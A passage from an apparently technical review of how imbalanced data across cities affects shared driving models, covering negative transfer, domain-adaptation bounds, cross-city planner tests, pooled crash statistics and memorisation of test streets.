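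error at B, trained on A and B > error at B, trained on B alone

The shared and local models must be trained with the same algorithm. If a company compares its shared network with a different, carefully tuned local system, the local system may perform better because of its design rather than because site A's data harmed the shared network.

The comparison also depends on how much data B has. Suppose B now needs a gap of 2.3 seconds rather than 4.0, while A still needs 2.0 and supplies 90% of the recordings. A model that can't tell the sites apart learns a gap of about 2.03 seconds. Individual gaps still have a standard deviation of one second. The table shows the expected squared error, including the random error from a limited sample.

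| Recordings from A and B | B, trained on B alone | B, pooled training | A, pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.002 |

With 10 recordings, B does better with the pooled model than with its own, because 10 examples are too few for a reliable estimate. But B's error is still almost eight times A's, so the benefit is unequal. With 100 recordings, B could do much better alone, so pooling makes it worse off, which is negative transfer. Pooling starts to hurt B at about 12 recordings from B.

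The Waymo detectors described earlier show both patterns. Pooling improved pedestrian detection in the suburbs, but the pooled detector still scored far lower there than in San Francisco, perhaps partly because suburban pedestrians are harder to detect. Pooling caused only one small drop, in San Francisco, the dominant site for pedestrians. So a minority site can be poorly served even when pooling helps it, and negative transfer can occur at the dominant site instead.

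Wang and colleagues argue in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) that negative transfer is unlikely at a site with no labelled examples, because the site has only a very weak model of its own for comparison. They add that nobody can calculate the local model's error in such cases. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a new client that it has found no negative transfer at the client's warehouse, and the robots could still perform badly there.

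It is also hard to say how common negative transfer is. Wang and colleagues had to alter standard image data sets to study it properly, because the collections within them were usually too similar.

### What learning theory guarantees

Several theorems limit how badly a model can do at a site that supplied little or none of its training data. For a model trained only at A, Ben-David and colleagues prove that, apart from an allowance for sampling error,

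error at B ≤ error at A + ½d + λ

*d* measures how different the two sites' inputs are, as far as models of this type can detect. An operator can estimate it roughly, without task labels, by training a classifier to guess which site an image came from. λ is the lowest combined error that a single model of this type can achieve at the two sites. If dented cartons require opposite actions at A and B, any model that isn't given the client's name will handle them wrongly at one site, so λ is large and the guarantee is weak.

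The limit gets looser when the sites are easier to tell apart, even though telling them apart fixed the following-gap model. It helped there because that model had examples from B to learn from. Even if a model trained only at A recognises that it is somewhere else, it has no examples of what to do there.

A second theorem covers training on a mixture of A's and B's data. It implies that once B has enough data of its own, it should ignore A's data, however much there is, because A's data introduces an error that B's own data can avoid. For a simple text classifier with 1,600 inputs, Ben-David and colleagues put the threshold at about 3,130 examples. The threshold rises with the capacity of the model, so it would be far higher for a large driving network. The researchers tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target. There was far too little data for the numerical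 limits to be meaningful, but the best weighting of the sources roughly followed the predicted pattern.

With several sites, the guarantee depends on how closely some weighted mix of them resembles the place where the robot will work, and it requires one model that does well on both. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) derives a newer guarantee of this type, with separate terms for differences in the inputs and differences in the right answers.

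Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, start instead from a separate model for each site. They show that a plain average of two models, each perfect at its own site, can be useless. If the right output is always 1 at A and always 0 at B, the average is ½ everywhere and has an error of ½ at both sites. It is better to weight each model by the probability that the input came from its site, as in the formula for the following gap. If every model has an error of at most ε at its own site, some combination of this kind keeps the error within ε (plus an arbitrarily small margin) on any mixture of the sites, including the smallest site alone.

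This guarantee is encouraging for minority sites, but it assumes that each site already has a good model, which a site with few examples may not. It also assumes one right answer for each input, which excludes the carton problem. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no practical way to find them. The guarantee covers only mixtures of known sites, so it does not apply to a city with unfamiliar conditions. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) extends the analysis to such cases, with guarantees that depend on how far the new site's data is from that of the known sites.

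All of these results are upper limits on average error. A low limit guarantees good performance, but a high one doesn't prove that the robot will do badly, and none of them implies that the dominant site must perform best. They also count a harmless mistake and a collision equally unless the loss distinguishes them. For an operator entering a new city, λ is hard to estimate because it depends on the right answers there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data from the new place to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

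## Driving models tested in cities they were not trained in

To measure how much performance drops elsewhere, researchers train a driving model in one city and test it in another that supplied no training data, which is called zero-shot transfer. If the drop were small even then, the fourth premise would be doubtful, because a model should normally do no worse in a city that supplied 5% of its data than in one that supplied none.

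### From Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used nuScenes to test LAW, a planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. They trained one version on 390 scenes from Boston and another on 310 from Singapore, then tested each in both cities.

They also tried different backbones, the part of the network that turns images into features. The original, Swin, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The alternatives, I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE, were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on images without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on nuScenes. While the planner was trained to drive, its backbone was either frozen or updated along with the rest (fine-tuning).

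The table shows six of the 19 versions. Each cell gives the L2 error in metres and the collision rate.

| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Singapore to Boston | Singapore to Singapore | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, ImageNet | 0.60, 0.32% | 1.11, 0.62% | 0.87, 0.58% | 5.86, 6.19% |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60, 0.34% | 0.78, 0.57% | 0.70, 0.31% | 5.87, 1.76% |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.59, 0.29% | 5.60, 3.49% | 0.73, 0.37% | 3.61, 5.00% |
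| Small I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, fine-tuned | 0.63, 0.31% | 0.62, 0.25% | 0.73, 0.46% | 3.93, 3.22% |
| Small I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79, 0.65% | 3.50, 6.53% | 2.50, 3.74% | 0.95, 0.49% |
| Small DINOv2, ImageNet, frozen | 1.53, 0.58% | 3.81, 6.73% | 3.70, 3.94% | 3.76, 4.94% |

With Swin, the model trained in Boston had almost 10 times the L2 error and 19 times the collision rate in Singapore that it had in Boston. The model trained in Singapore had only 1.28 times the L2 error when tested in Boston, and its collision rate barely changed.

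These ratios compare results from two different cities, so they also reflect any difference in how hard the cities are. Singapore seems to be harder, since the local Swin model had an error of 0.87 metres there, against 0.60 for the local model in Boston. Comparing two models in the same city is fairer. The Boston model's error in Singapore was 6.7 times the local model's, and the Singapore model's error in Boston was 1.9 times the local model's. The loss is still much larger when moving from Boston to Singapore, but the loss in the other direction no longer looks negligible.

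Naeinian and colleagues link this asymmetry to left-hand traffic in Singapore. But a model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston also has to switch sides, so the side of the road can't explain the asymmetry by itself. Singapore's recordings may be more varied, or Boston's streets may be easier to drive.

The Boston-trained Swin planner may have badly misjudged speed in Singapore. Its error there grew by a factor of 2.3, from 3.55 metres one second ahead to 8.14 metres three seconds ahead. In Boston, it grew by a factor of 3.4, from 0.28 to 0.95 metres. A planner that heads for the wrong lane should start close to the human's path and drift away from it, so an error of several metres within the first second looks more like misjudged speed. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the collapse in Singapore has less to do with left-hand traffic than it first appears.

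### A good ratio from a poor planner

The study's most hopeful result came from the small I-JEPA backbone pretrained on wide nuScenes images. When the model trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, its L2 error rose by a factor of only 1.20 and its collision rate fell. Naeinian and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining on driving images makes planners more robust to a change of city.

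The paper does not state that the target city was left out of the nuScenes images used for pretraining. If Singapore's images were included, the backbone had already learned from its streets and the test was not strictly zero-shot. The result could still be useful to an operator, because it would support pretraining on unlabelled images recorded in a new city before launch. But it would provide little evidence of how a model performs in a city absent from its training data.

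The same backbone also did badly when the planner trained and drove in Singapore, with an error of 2.50 metres. The planner trained in Boston drove much better in Singapore than the one trained there. Most likely the training on Singapore alone went wrong. Geography can't explain the difference, and neither can the amount of data, since Singapore had only a fifth fewer scenes. The backbone was good enough, since the planner's error was 0.61 metres when it trained on both cities together. Each result comes from a single run, so nobody can tell how often training goes wrong like this.

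Fourteen of the 19 versions, including every version with DINOv2 or MAE, had an error above 1.6 metres when they were trained and tested in Singapore. This makes some of the transfer ratios misleading. The DINOv2 planner in the table has a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston because it was about equally bad in both cities.

Only five versions of the planner drove well when trained and tested in Singapore, with errors below 0.9 metres. With the same five backbones, every planner trained in Boston failed in Singapore, with errors of at least 3.6 metres, while four of the five trained in Singapore coped in Boston. The asymmetry between the two cities therefore holds up fairly well among planners that worked. The benefit of pretraining on nuScenes does not hold up in this group, since both backbones pretrained on it had errors of about 4 metres in Singapore after training in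 Boston.

The supplement gives the promising variant's error when trained and tested in Boston as 1.38 metres, while the main table gives 0.79, which adds to the doubts. Several of the variant's other same-city results in the supplement are identical to the cross-city results, which suggests a copying mistake. The Swin figures match between the supplement and the main table.

### Why SparseDrive lost much less

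*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* is mainly about adapting models while they drive. Without adaptation, its Boston-trained SparseDrive planner had an L2 error of 0.61 metres in Boston, almost the same as Swin's 0.60, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Moving from Boston to Singapore therefore roughly doubled the error in this study, compared with a nearly tenfold increase in the Swin study.

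There are several plausible reasons for the difference:

- SparseDrive trained for 110 passes through the data and LAW for 12. Two planners can reach the same error at home while one of them has learned something much more fragile.
- SparseDrive also learns to detect objects, so it can plan around the cars it finds. This might transfer better than a direct link from images to a path.
- SparseDrive uses the car's recorded positions as well as its cameras. A planner that has to judge its own speed from images could easily get it wrong on unfamiliar streets.
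- The Swin result could be partly an accident of one training run. With another backbone, LAW's own error in Singapore was only 0.95 metres.

Neither study varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Still, the comparison is a good reason to treat the tenfold increase as one planner's result rather than the general effect of moving from Boston to Singapore.

Even the doubling may overstate the effect of the training city, because the SparseDrive test did not include a version trained in Singapore. If Singapore is as much harder for SparseDrive as it was for Swin, a model trained there would have an error of about 0.88 metres, and the Boston model's error would be only 1.2 to 1.5 times that.

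The collision rates are harder to interpret. SparseDrive's rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, a 10- to 51-fold increase that is about as bad as Swin's in relative terms. This ratio is unreliable because Boston's 77 validation scenes contain only about 3,000 labelled moments, so 0.01% is less than one collision, and one more in Boston would change the ratio several-fold. The absolute increase is more informative: at most half a percentage point for SparseDrive, against almost six points for Swin.

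The increase can be larger than the half-point average where driving is difficult. The SparseDrive study also picked out scenes with strong interaction between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. In these scenes, the Boston-trained planner had an L2 error of 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, but a collision rate of 1.15%. That rate must be based on only a few collisions, because adding artificial fog to the same scenes lowered it to 0.51%.

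### Four cities, with very different amounts of data

Naeinian and colleagues also trained planners on each of NAVSIM's four cities. The table gives the PDMS of TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and LiDAR, with an ordinary supervised backbone.

| Trained in | Hours of data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
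| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The planner trained in Las Vegas scored 22 points lower in Boston than in Las Vegas, 34 points lower in Pittsburgh and 44 points lower in Singapore. Much of that gap reflects how easy Las Vegas is to drive in, since the planner trained in Boston also scored higher there than in Boston.

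Overall, the Las Vegas planner did about as well as the local planners. It scored 6 points lower than the local planner in Boston, but 2 points higher in Pittsburgh and 4 points higher in Singapore. The local planners in Pittsburgh and Singapore had less than 10 hours of training data each, while the Las Vegas planner had 73 hours.

Changing the mix of data made a much bigger difference. The planner trained on all four cities beat the Las Vegas planner by 14 points in Boston, 21 in Pittsburgh and 15 in Singapore, and scored less than one point lower in Las Vegas. It also had 38% more data, but the extra hours barely matter in Las Vegas, so the gains elsewhere probably come mostly from where the hours were recorded. Traffic drives on the right in Las Vegas, Boston and Pittsburgh, so the gaps in Boston and Pittsburgh don't come from a change in driving side.

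Whether moving from Boston to Singapore is worse than the reverse also depends on what each planner is compared with. Naeinian and colleagues say it is consistently worse. On NAVSIM, that is true if each planner is compared with its own score at home, since the Boston planner fell from 73.3 to 41.5 in Singapore, while the Singapore planner did slightly better in Boston than at home. The move from Singapore to Boston is worse if each planner is compared with one trained in the test city. The Boston planner matched the local one in Singapore, but the Singapore planner scored 28 points below the local one in Boston. With less than half as much data as Boston, Singapore was a poor place to train a planner.

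A similar problem affects the study's ranking of training cities. Boston ranks first because the planner trained there has the highest average score in the other three cities, 56.8, compared with 55.8 for the Las Vegas planner. But the Boston planner's average includes Las Vegas, an easy city, which the Las Vegas planner's average excludes. In Pittsburgh and Singapore, where neither planner was trained, the Las Vegas planner did better.

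Pretraining helped more on NAVSIM than on nuScenes, at least for a version of the planner without LiDAR. A frozen MAE backbone pretrained on square nuScenes images raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by about 4 points over the supervised backbone. A larger MAE backbone pretrained only on ImageNet raised it by about 3 points, so most of the benefit may not require driving images. With LiDAR, the same nuScenes backbone changed the scores only slightly for planners trained in Las Vegas, Boston or Pittsburgh, and lowered them by 15 points for the planner trained in Singapore.

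### New cities without the cameras

A planner can fail in a new city because it misreads the images or because it doesn't know how to behave there. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour separately, using planners that receive the positions of lanes, cars and pedestrians directly. The planners were trained on nuPlan and tested on drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, converted into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios. In each scenario, the planner replaces a recorded car for 15 seconds.

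Planners that had learned by imitation did badly, and overall scores fell by up to 76%. The rule-based planner had the fewest collisions but made less progress. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, held up better than the imitation planners, possibly because it had practised recovering from bad situations, which are mostly absent from the human driving that imitation planners learn from. The Boston-trained planner that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested in simulated Singapore traffic also failed more than half the time. It received positions instead of images, so better vision alone won't close the gap between cities.

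The 76% is probably not all due to geography. The new scenarios include parking lots and pedestrian areas, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's usual test, and a planner trained on German streets might also do badly on them. The scoring made the test easier, though, because a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before failing, instead of the usual 30 centimetres. The benchmark is also skewed toward one city, with 41% of its scenarios coming from Sindelfingen, where several of the researchers work for Mercedes-Benz.

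### Is it the city or the conditions?

A new city often differs in light, weather and types of street. Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of location. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed such conditions one at a time in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings as the car moves. They measured how often a model drove for about seven seconds without a failure such as leaving the road.

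Going from rural to urban streets reduced performance by 31% on average, and so did going from day to night. Replacing nearby cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. The effects weren't additive. Going from rural to urban streets and from day to night together reduced performance by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, while going from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%.

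Transfer was asymmetric here too. Performance fell 67% when models trained at night were tested by day, more than twice the drop in the other direction, even though traffic stayed on the same side of the road. An operator whose first city is mostly dark or snowy for part of the year can't assume it will lose the same amount of performance as a company expanding in the other direction.

The study also gives cleaner evidence for pretraining than the nuScenes experiment. A small model without pretrained features succeeded in 63% of runs after one change and 49% after three. With features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text, the success rate stayed between 87% and 90%, but each decision took over two seconds, far too slow for a car. With features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the success rate stayed above 81% and each decision took about 40 milliseconds.

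More varied recordings from the same kind of place also helped. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural driving at night to rural driving by day, the success rate on urban streets by day rose from 61% to 70%, while the rate in the conditions used for training fell by less than two percentage points. If this carries over to real roads, a fleet could prepare for a new city partly by recording more conditions in a city where it already operates. That is far from certain, because the tests took place in simulation and treated "urban" as a single category, so they can't show how Boston differs from Singapore.

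### From no data to a small share

These experiments mostly test the most extreme skew, in which one city supplies all the training data and the other supplies none. Few operators would run robots in a city for long without recording data there, so the more common case is a city that supplies a small share, such as 5% or 10%. The zero-shot loss doesn't measure how well a model would perform in that case.

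In NAVSIM, TransFuser scored 45.3 in Singapore after training on Las Vegas alone and 59.9 after training on all four cities, with Singapore supplying about 6% of the hours. That is a substantial gain for a small share, but the four-city training also added 22 hours from Boston and Pittsburgh, which may have helped in Singapore too. The study doesn't include an equal mix of the four cities, so it doesn't show how much the 6% share still lowers the Singapore score.

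When a city supplies only a small share of the training data, how much the model's driving there suffers depends a lot on why the model fails. If it can tell the cities apart and mainly lacks examples, the first few hours of data from a new city should help far more than later ones, and most of the zero-shot loss could disappear once that city makes up 5% of the data. If the model has to compromise between cities, as in the earlier example of following gaps, a small share may help very little.

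## How pooled test scores hide weak places

A score pooled over all sites can hide a loss at some of them (the second half of the fourth premise), partly because sites with few test trips have little effect on the average. Suppose a fleet fails on 1% of test trips at every site, and 95% of test trips come from dominant sites. If the failure rate at the other sites doubles to 2%, the fleet average rises to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%, a relative increase of only 5%.

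This assumes that trips initially fail equally often at every site. If the minority sites start with three times the failure rate of the others, doubling their rate raises the fleet average by about 14%, but if they start with a third of the others' rate, doubling it raises the average by less than 2%. Trouble at an easy site is therefore the easiest to miss. Differences of this size are realistic. In the areas where Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers, the human rate of injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

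### Too few failures to tell

Even when each site is scored separately, a minority site's score is imprecise because the site records so few failures. With 10,000 test trips, the dominant sites in the example would record about 95 failures and the others about 5. After the doubling, the others would record about 10 failures in 500 trips. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from just under 1% to 3.7%, which includes the original 1%, so the rate may not have changed. The fleet's total would rise from 100 to 105, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 10. With 2,000 trips and 40 failures at the minority sites, the interval would be 1.4% to 2.7%, and the increase would be clear.

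A real fleet's pooled crash rate can also hide a weak city. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 3.2% of them in Atlanta. Its published rates imply about 182 crashes with a reported injury, about seven of them in Atlanta. Seven crashes in 8.6 million miles is 0.81 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 1.67. The rate in the other cities is 0.67, so Atlanta's true rate could be anywhere from half to two and a half times that. If Atlanta's crashes doubled, the fleet's overall rate would rise by about 4%.

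The same seven crashes are enough to show that the cars have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers in Atlanta, whose 6.44 crashes per million miles is far above the whole interval. An operator can therefore show that its cars do better than human drivers in a new city long before it can show that the shared model drives as well there as in Phoenix. Even the comparison with human drivers is weak for rarer crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of recording none.

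Small sites can also drop out of the average. According to the release notes for its crash data, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from both the city comparisons and the "All Locations" figure because its cars had driven too few miles there. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but an average labelled "all locations" can then omit the newest sites.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but the results varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where limited service began only in 2024, the cars had 4% more crashes than human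 drivers.

The study covers only 64 driverless crashes, so Austin probably contributed just a handful. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two sources count different kinds of crash, but the early Austin result was probably at least partly noise. The 68% average hid that result, and the separate Austin figure was too uncertain to act on.

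### Test scenes on training streets

A larger test doesn't help much if it uses the streets the model was trained on. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The traffic differs because the scenes come from different drives, but the kerbs, lanes and crossings are mostly the same, so a planner could score well partly by remembering them.

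Researchers who train models to draw road maps from sensor data had already found this problem. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) traced it to data sets such as nuScenes, where the overlap is almost as large. With separate training and test areas, some models' scores fell by more than 45 points out of 100. This didn't show whether driving scores suffer too, since a car can drive well with a poor map.

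To test this, Poh and colleagues made a new split of NAVSIM by area. Each area belongs entirely to the training, validation or test set, and each set includes all four cities. Only 0.2% of the new test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They then trained the same planners on the original training set and on the new one, which is almost the same size.

Comparing the two versions on their own test sets would be misleading, because Las Vegas makes up 56% of the new test set and 34% of the original. The team therefore compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version may have trained on other drives along the same street, while the new version has not.

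DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, uses cameras and LiDAR. Latent TransFuser is a camera-only version of TransFuser. DrivoR, introduced in *Driving on Registers*, condenses its camera images into a compact summary, proposes several paths and picks the highest-rated one. Ego-MLP's only input is the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place.

| Planner | PDMS, original training set | PDMS, separate areas | Loss | Scenes scoring zero |
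|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP's drop in score is a rough guide to how much the two training sets differ in ways unrelated to recognising streets. Subtracting it leaves a drop of 1.9 to 4.5 points for the planners with sensors.

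A drop of a few points in the average score hides large losses in some scenes. The share of scenes scoring zero roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, while the remaining scenes lost at most 1.4 points. Not all of the new zeros are serious, since a plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres scores the same as one that leaves it by several metres. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. For DiffusionDrive, nearly half came from larger exits.

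### Where the loss occurs

The best evidence that memory is responsible is that models trained on the original set lost most or all of their advantage on routes the training drives hadn't covered. Poh and colleagues checked whether an original training drive had passed within 5 metres of each test scene in roughly the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, the original versions beat the new ones by 6.9 points for DiffusionDrive, 5.0 for Latent TransFuser and 4.0 for DrivoR. In the other 1,172 scenes, the advantage was 0.7 points for DiffusionDrive and 0.3 for DrivoR. Latent TransFuser did 2.8 points worse with the original training set, which the team traced to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

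So the original training set made the planners drive better only on streets they had seen. The comparison provides little evidence about Las Vegas, however, because only 41 test scenes there had no training drive nearby.

The next table gives the result for each city, ordered from the most training data (Las Vegas) to the least (Singapore). The percentages in the second column are calculated from the scene counts, and the last two columns give the loss on streets with a training drive.

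| City | Test scenes with a training drive | DiffusionDrive's loss there | DrivoR's loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 99% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Boston | 77% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Pittsburgh | 87% | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| Singapore | 68% | 6.5 | 3.7 |

Almost every test scene in the dominant city is on a familiar street, while about a third of Singapore's are on unfamiliar ones. Skewed data can therefore inflate the dominant site's score in an ordinary test, because its cars have driven most of its test streets before. But familiarity helped most in Pittsburgh and relatively little in Las Vegas, perhaps because Las Vegas is easier to drive in. DiffusionDrive's average loss of about 6 points also hides this difference between cities.

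### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map of the area around the car, about 65% of which is out of sight. Poh and colleagues scored the maps from 0 to 1 by how much the predicted road overlapped the real one. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on hidden road and 0.66 on visible road. With separate areas, the scores fell to 0.48 and 0.54.

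A planner can guess some hidden road because roads tend to continue, and the 0.48 suggests how much accuracy such guessing can achieve. The rest of the original version's accuracy most likely comes from earlier drives, since the planner's input covers only the current moment. That version even predicted hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones.

In one example, the original versions also reproduced a gap in the map labels where the cameras showed drivable ground. If memory can override the cameras in this way, a planner could be wrong about a familiar street after roadworks, although the study didn't test this.

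Training on maps doesn't cause the problem. Without the map task, the gap between the two versions stayed at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points for Latent TransFuser. DrivoR never had a map task.

The team found a similar pattern on nuScenes, where separating the training and test areas raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79% and its L2 error from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. This evidence is weaker because the two versions had different test scenes. SparseDrive's object detection also fell by about a fifth, so the new scenes may have been harder.

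### Leaving out Pittsburgh

Another way to test for memorised places is to remove a whole city from training. Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene, about 9% of the original training set. On Pittsburgh test scenes, DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and Latent TransFuser's from 79.4 to 68.8. Both lost less than one point in the other cities.

DiffusionDrive's score falls by nearly 11 points in Pittsburgh, but its pooled score would fall by only about 2.6 points because Pittsburgh supplies a fifth of the test scenes. If Pittsburgh supplied 5% of them, the pooled score would fall by about one point, which a team might dismiss as noise.

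Unfamiliar streets don't explain all of that loss, because Ego-MLP can't recognise a street and still lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The planners may also have missed general habits such as typical local speeds. Still, keeping other Pittsburgh streets in the training data doesn't seem to have helped much. When the team trained and tested on separate areas within the cities, DiffusionDrive lost about 14 points in Pittsburgh and Latent TransFuser about 7, an average close to the loss from removing the whole city. This comparison is only approximate because the test scenes differed.

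Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, got the opposite result in a similar experiment. DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when they removed Pittsburgh from its training data. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with longer routes, leaving out two towns changed DrivoR's driving score in those towns only from 61.0 to 61.2. They conclude that memorised geography is unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

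Their paper is mostly about a different weakness of NAVSIM, which is that a model can score well without seeing the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. These features describe the road and perhaps how busy it usually is, but not the current traffic. DrivoR still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. It drove cautiously where traffic was likely, and the car's initial motion often showed that the human driver was already braking.

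Löwens and colleagues think the problem is that NAVSIM hardly requires a planner to react to other road users. Separating the test streets from the training streets wouldn't fix this, because a planner can still see the layout of a new street through its cameras. On Bench2Drive, which is more demanding, replacing the cameras with memories cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7.

They also gave DrivoR memories in addition to its cameras, and its NAVSIM score stayed at 93.7. The cameras may already show everything useful about the layout, or DrivoR may have learned the layout in training, which covered nearly all of the test streets. Repeating the test with a version trained on separate areas, and giving it memories of the test streets only when it drives, would help tell these explanations apart.

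### What would settle the disagreement

The two Pittsburgh experiments used different planners and different scores. Löwens and colleagues used a two-stage test called navhard. The planner first drives from a recorded scene, then from computer-rendered views at positions that the car might have reached. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the scoring formula, which multiplies the first-stage score by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. Second-stage starting points close to the end of the first plan get most of the weight.

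Poh and colleagues tested only recorded scenes and leave open whether memory also helps on rendered ones. But rendering alone probably can't explain the disagreement. On the recorded first-stage scenes of navhard, DiffusionDrive's Pittsburgh score fell from 68.3 to 48.9 without Pittsburgh in training, and Latent TransFuser's fell from 62.3 to 46.4. Because the final score is the product of the stage scores, these drops of more than a quarter should lower it by roughly as much, unless the second-stage score improves.

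DrivoR may depend less on memory than the other two. It lost the least when Poh and colleagues separated the areas, but it still lost 9.1 points on familiar Pittsburgh streets, and they didn't test it with the whole city removed.

The training data may also differ. Löwens and colleagues say that about 80% of the training set remained after they removed Pittsburgh, whereas Poh and colleagues kept 91%. Chance could also contribute, since the Pittsburgh portion of navhard has only 174 recorded scenes from 19 drives. Poh and colleagues' 95% intervals for the loss on these scenes are 13 to 17 points wide. A rise of 3.7 points is therefore poor evidence that leaving out Pittsburgh helps, and the true effect could be a modest loss.

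The most useful experiment would be to train DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and report the scores for the two stages separately. The rendered scenes already exist. If removing Pittsburgh lowered only the first-stage score, memory would mainly help on recorded routes. If it lowered neither score, DrivoR's loss on separate areas would need another explanation.

Until then, the street-by-street comparison is the stronger evidence that planners remember places, because it includes a planner without sensors as a control and repeated training runs for two of the others. DrivoR had only one run per training set. Löwens and colleagues are right that memory isn't the main source of DrivoR's score, since it still reached 89.7 on separate areas, but memory can prevent a large share of the failures even if it adds little to the average.

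### Familiar addresses

A robotaxi that stays on the same streets benefits from remembering them, so a test on those streets predicts next month's service fairly well. The test is much less useful for predicting how the car will drive after the service expands to new streets, because part of the score reflects memory of particular places rather than driving skill. Scoring each city separately doesn't fix this, since each city's test may use streets from its own training data.

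Overlap between training and test streets also makes some of the earlier comparisons between cities less certain. The planner that Naeinian and colleagues trained on all four NAVSIM cities beat their Las Vegas planner by 14 to 21 points in the other three cities. If they used the standard test scenes, some of that gain probably came from having seen the test streets, and the rest from learning how to drive in those cities.

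*Localization Is All You Evaluate* distinguishes tests on new streets in a known city from tests in a new city. An operator extending its service area in Boston needs to test on new streets there, while one preparing to launch in Singapore needs a test in a new city. Holding back streets for testing is hardest at a site with a small share of the data, because one or two routes may supply most of its recordings and the operator needs them for training.

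## More cities or more hours from the same city

The fifth premise is that more data from the dominant site does not repair the loss elsewhere. One way to test this is to add recordings from one city at a time and measure how much each addition helps. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA, New York University and the University of Ottawa, did roughly that in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their method, MOSAIC, chooses which clips to add to a training set when only some will fit.

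### Adding one clip at a time

The team cut nuPlan recordings into 10-second clips and trained a planner called Hydra-MDP on 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 31,539 clips formed a pool. MOSAIC then works in three steps:

1. Group the pool by city. Within each city, put the clips that the first planner handles worst at the top of the list.
2. Train the planner briefly with 200 extra clips from one city and note how much its score rises, then do the same with 400. Fit the curve a(1 − e^(−n/τ)) to the two results, where *n* is the number of clips added, *a* is the most that city could ever contribute and *τ* sets how slowly its gains run out. Repeat for every city.
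3. Add clips one by one, each from the city whose curve predicts the largest gain from its next clip, until the budget runs out. Then retrain the planner from scratch.

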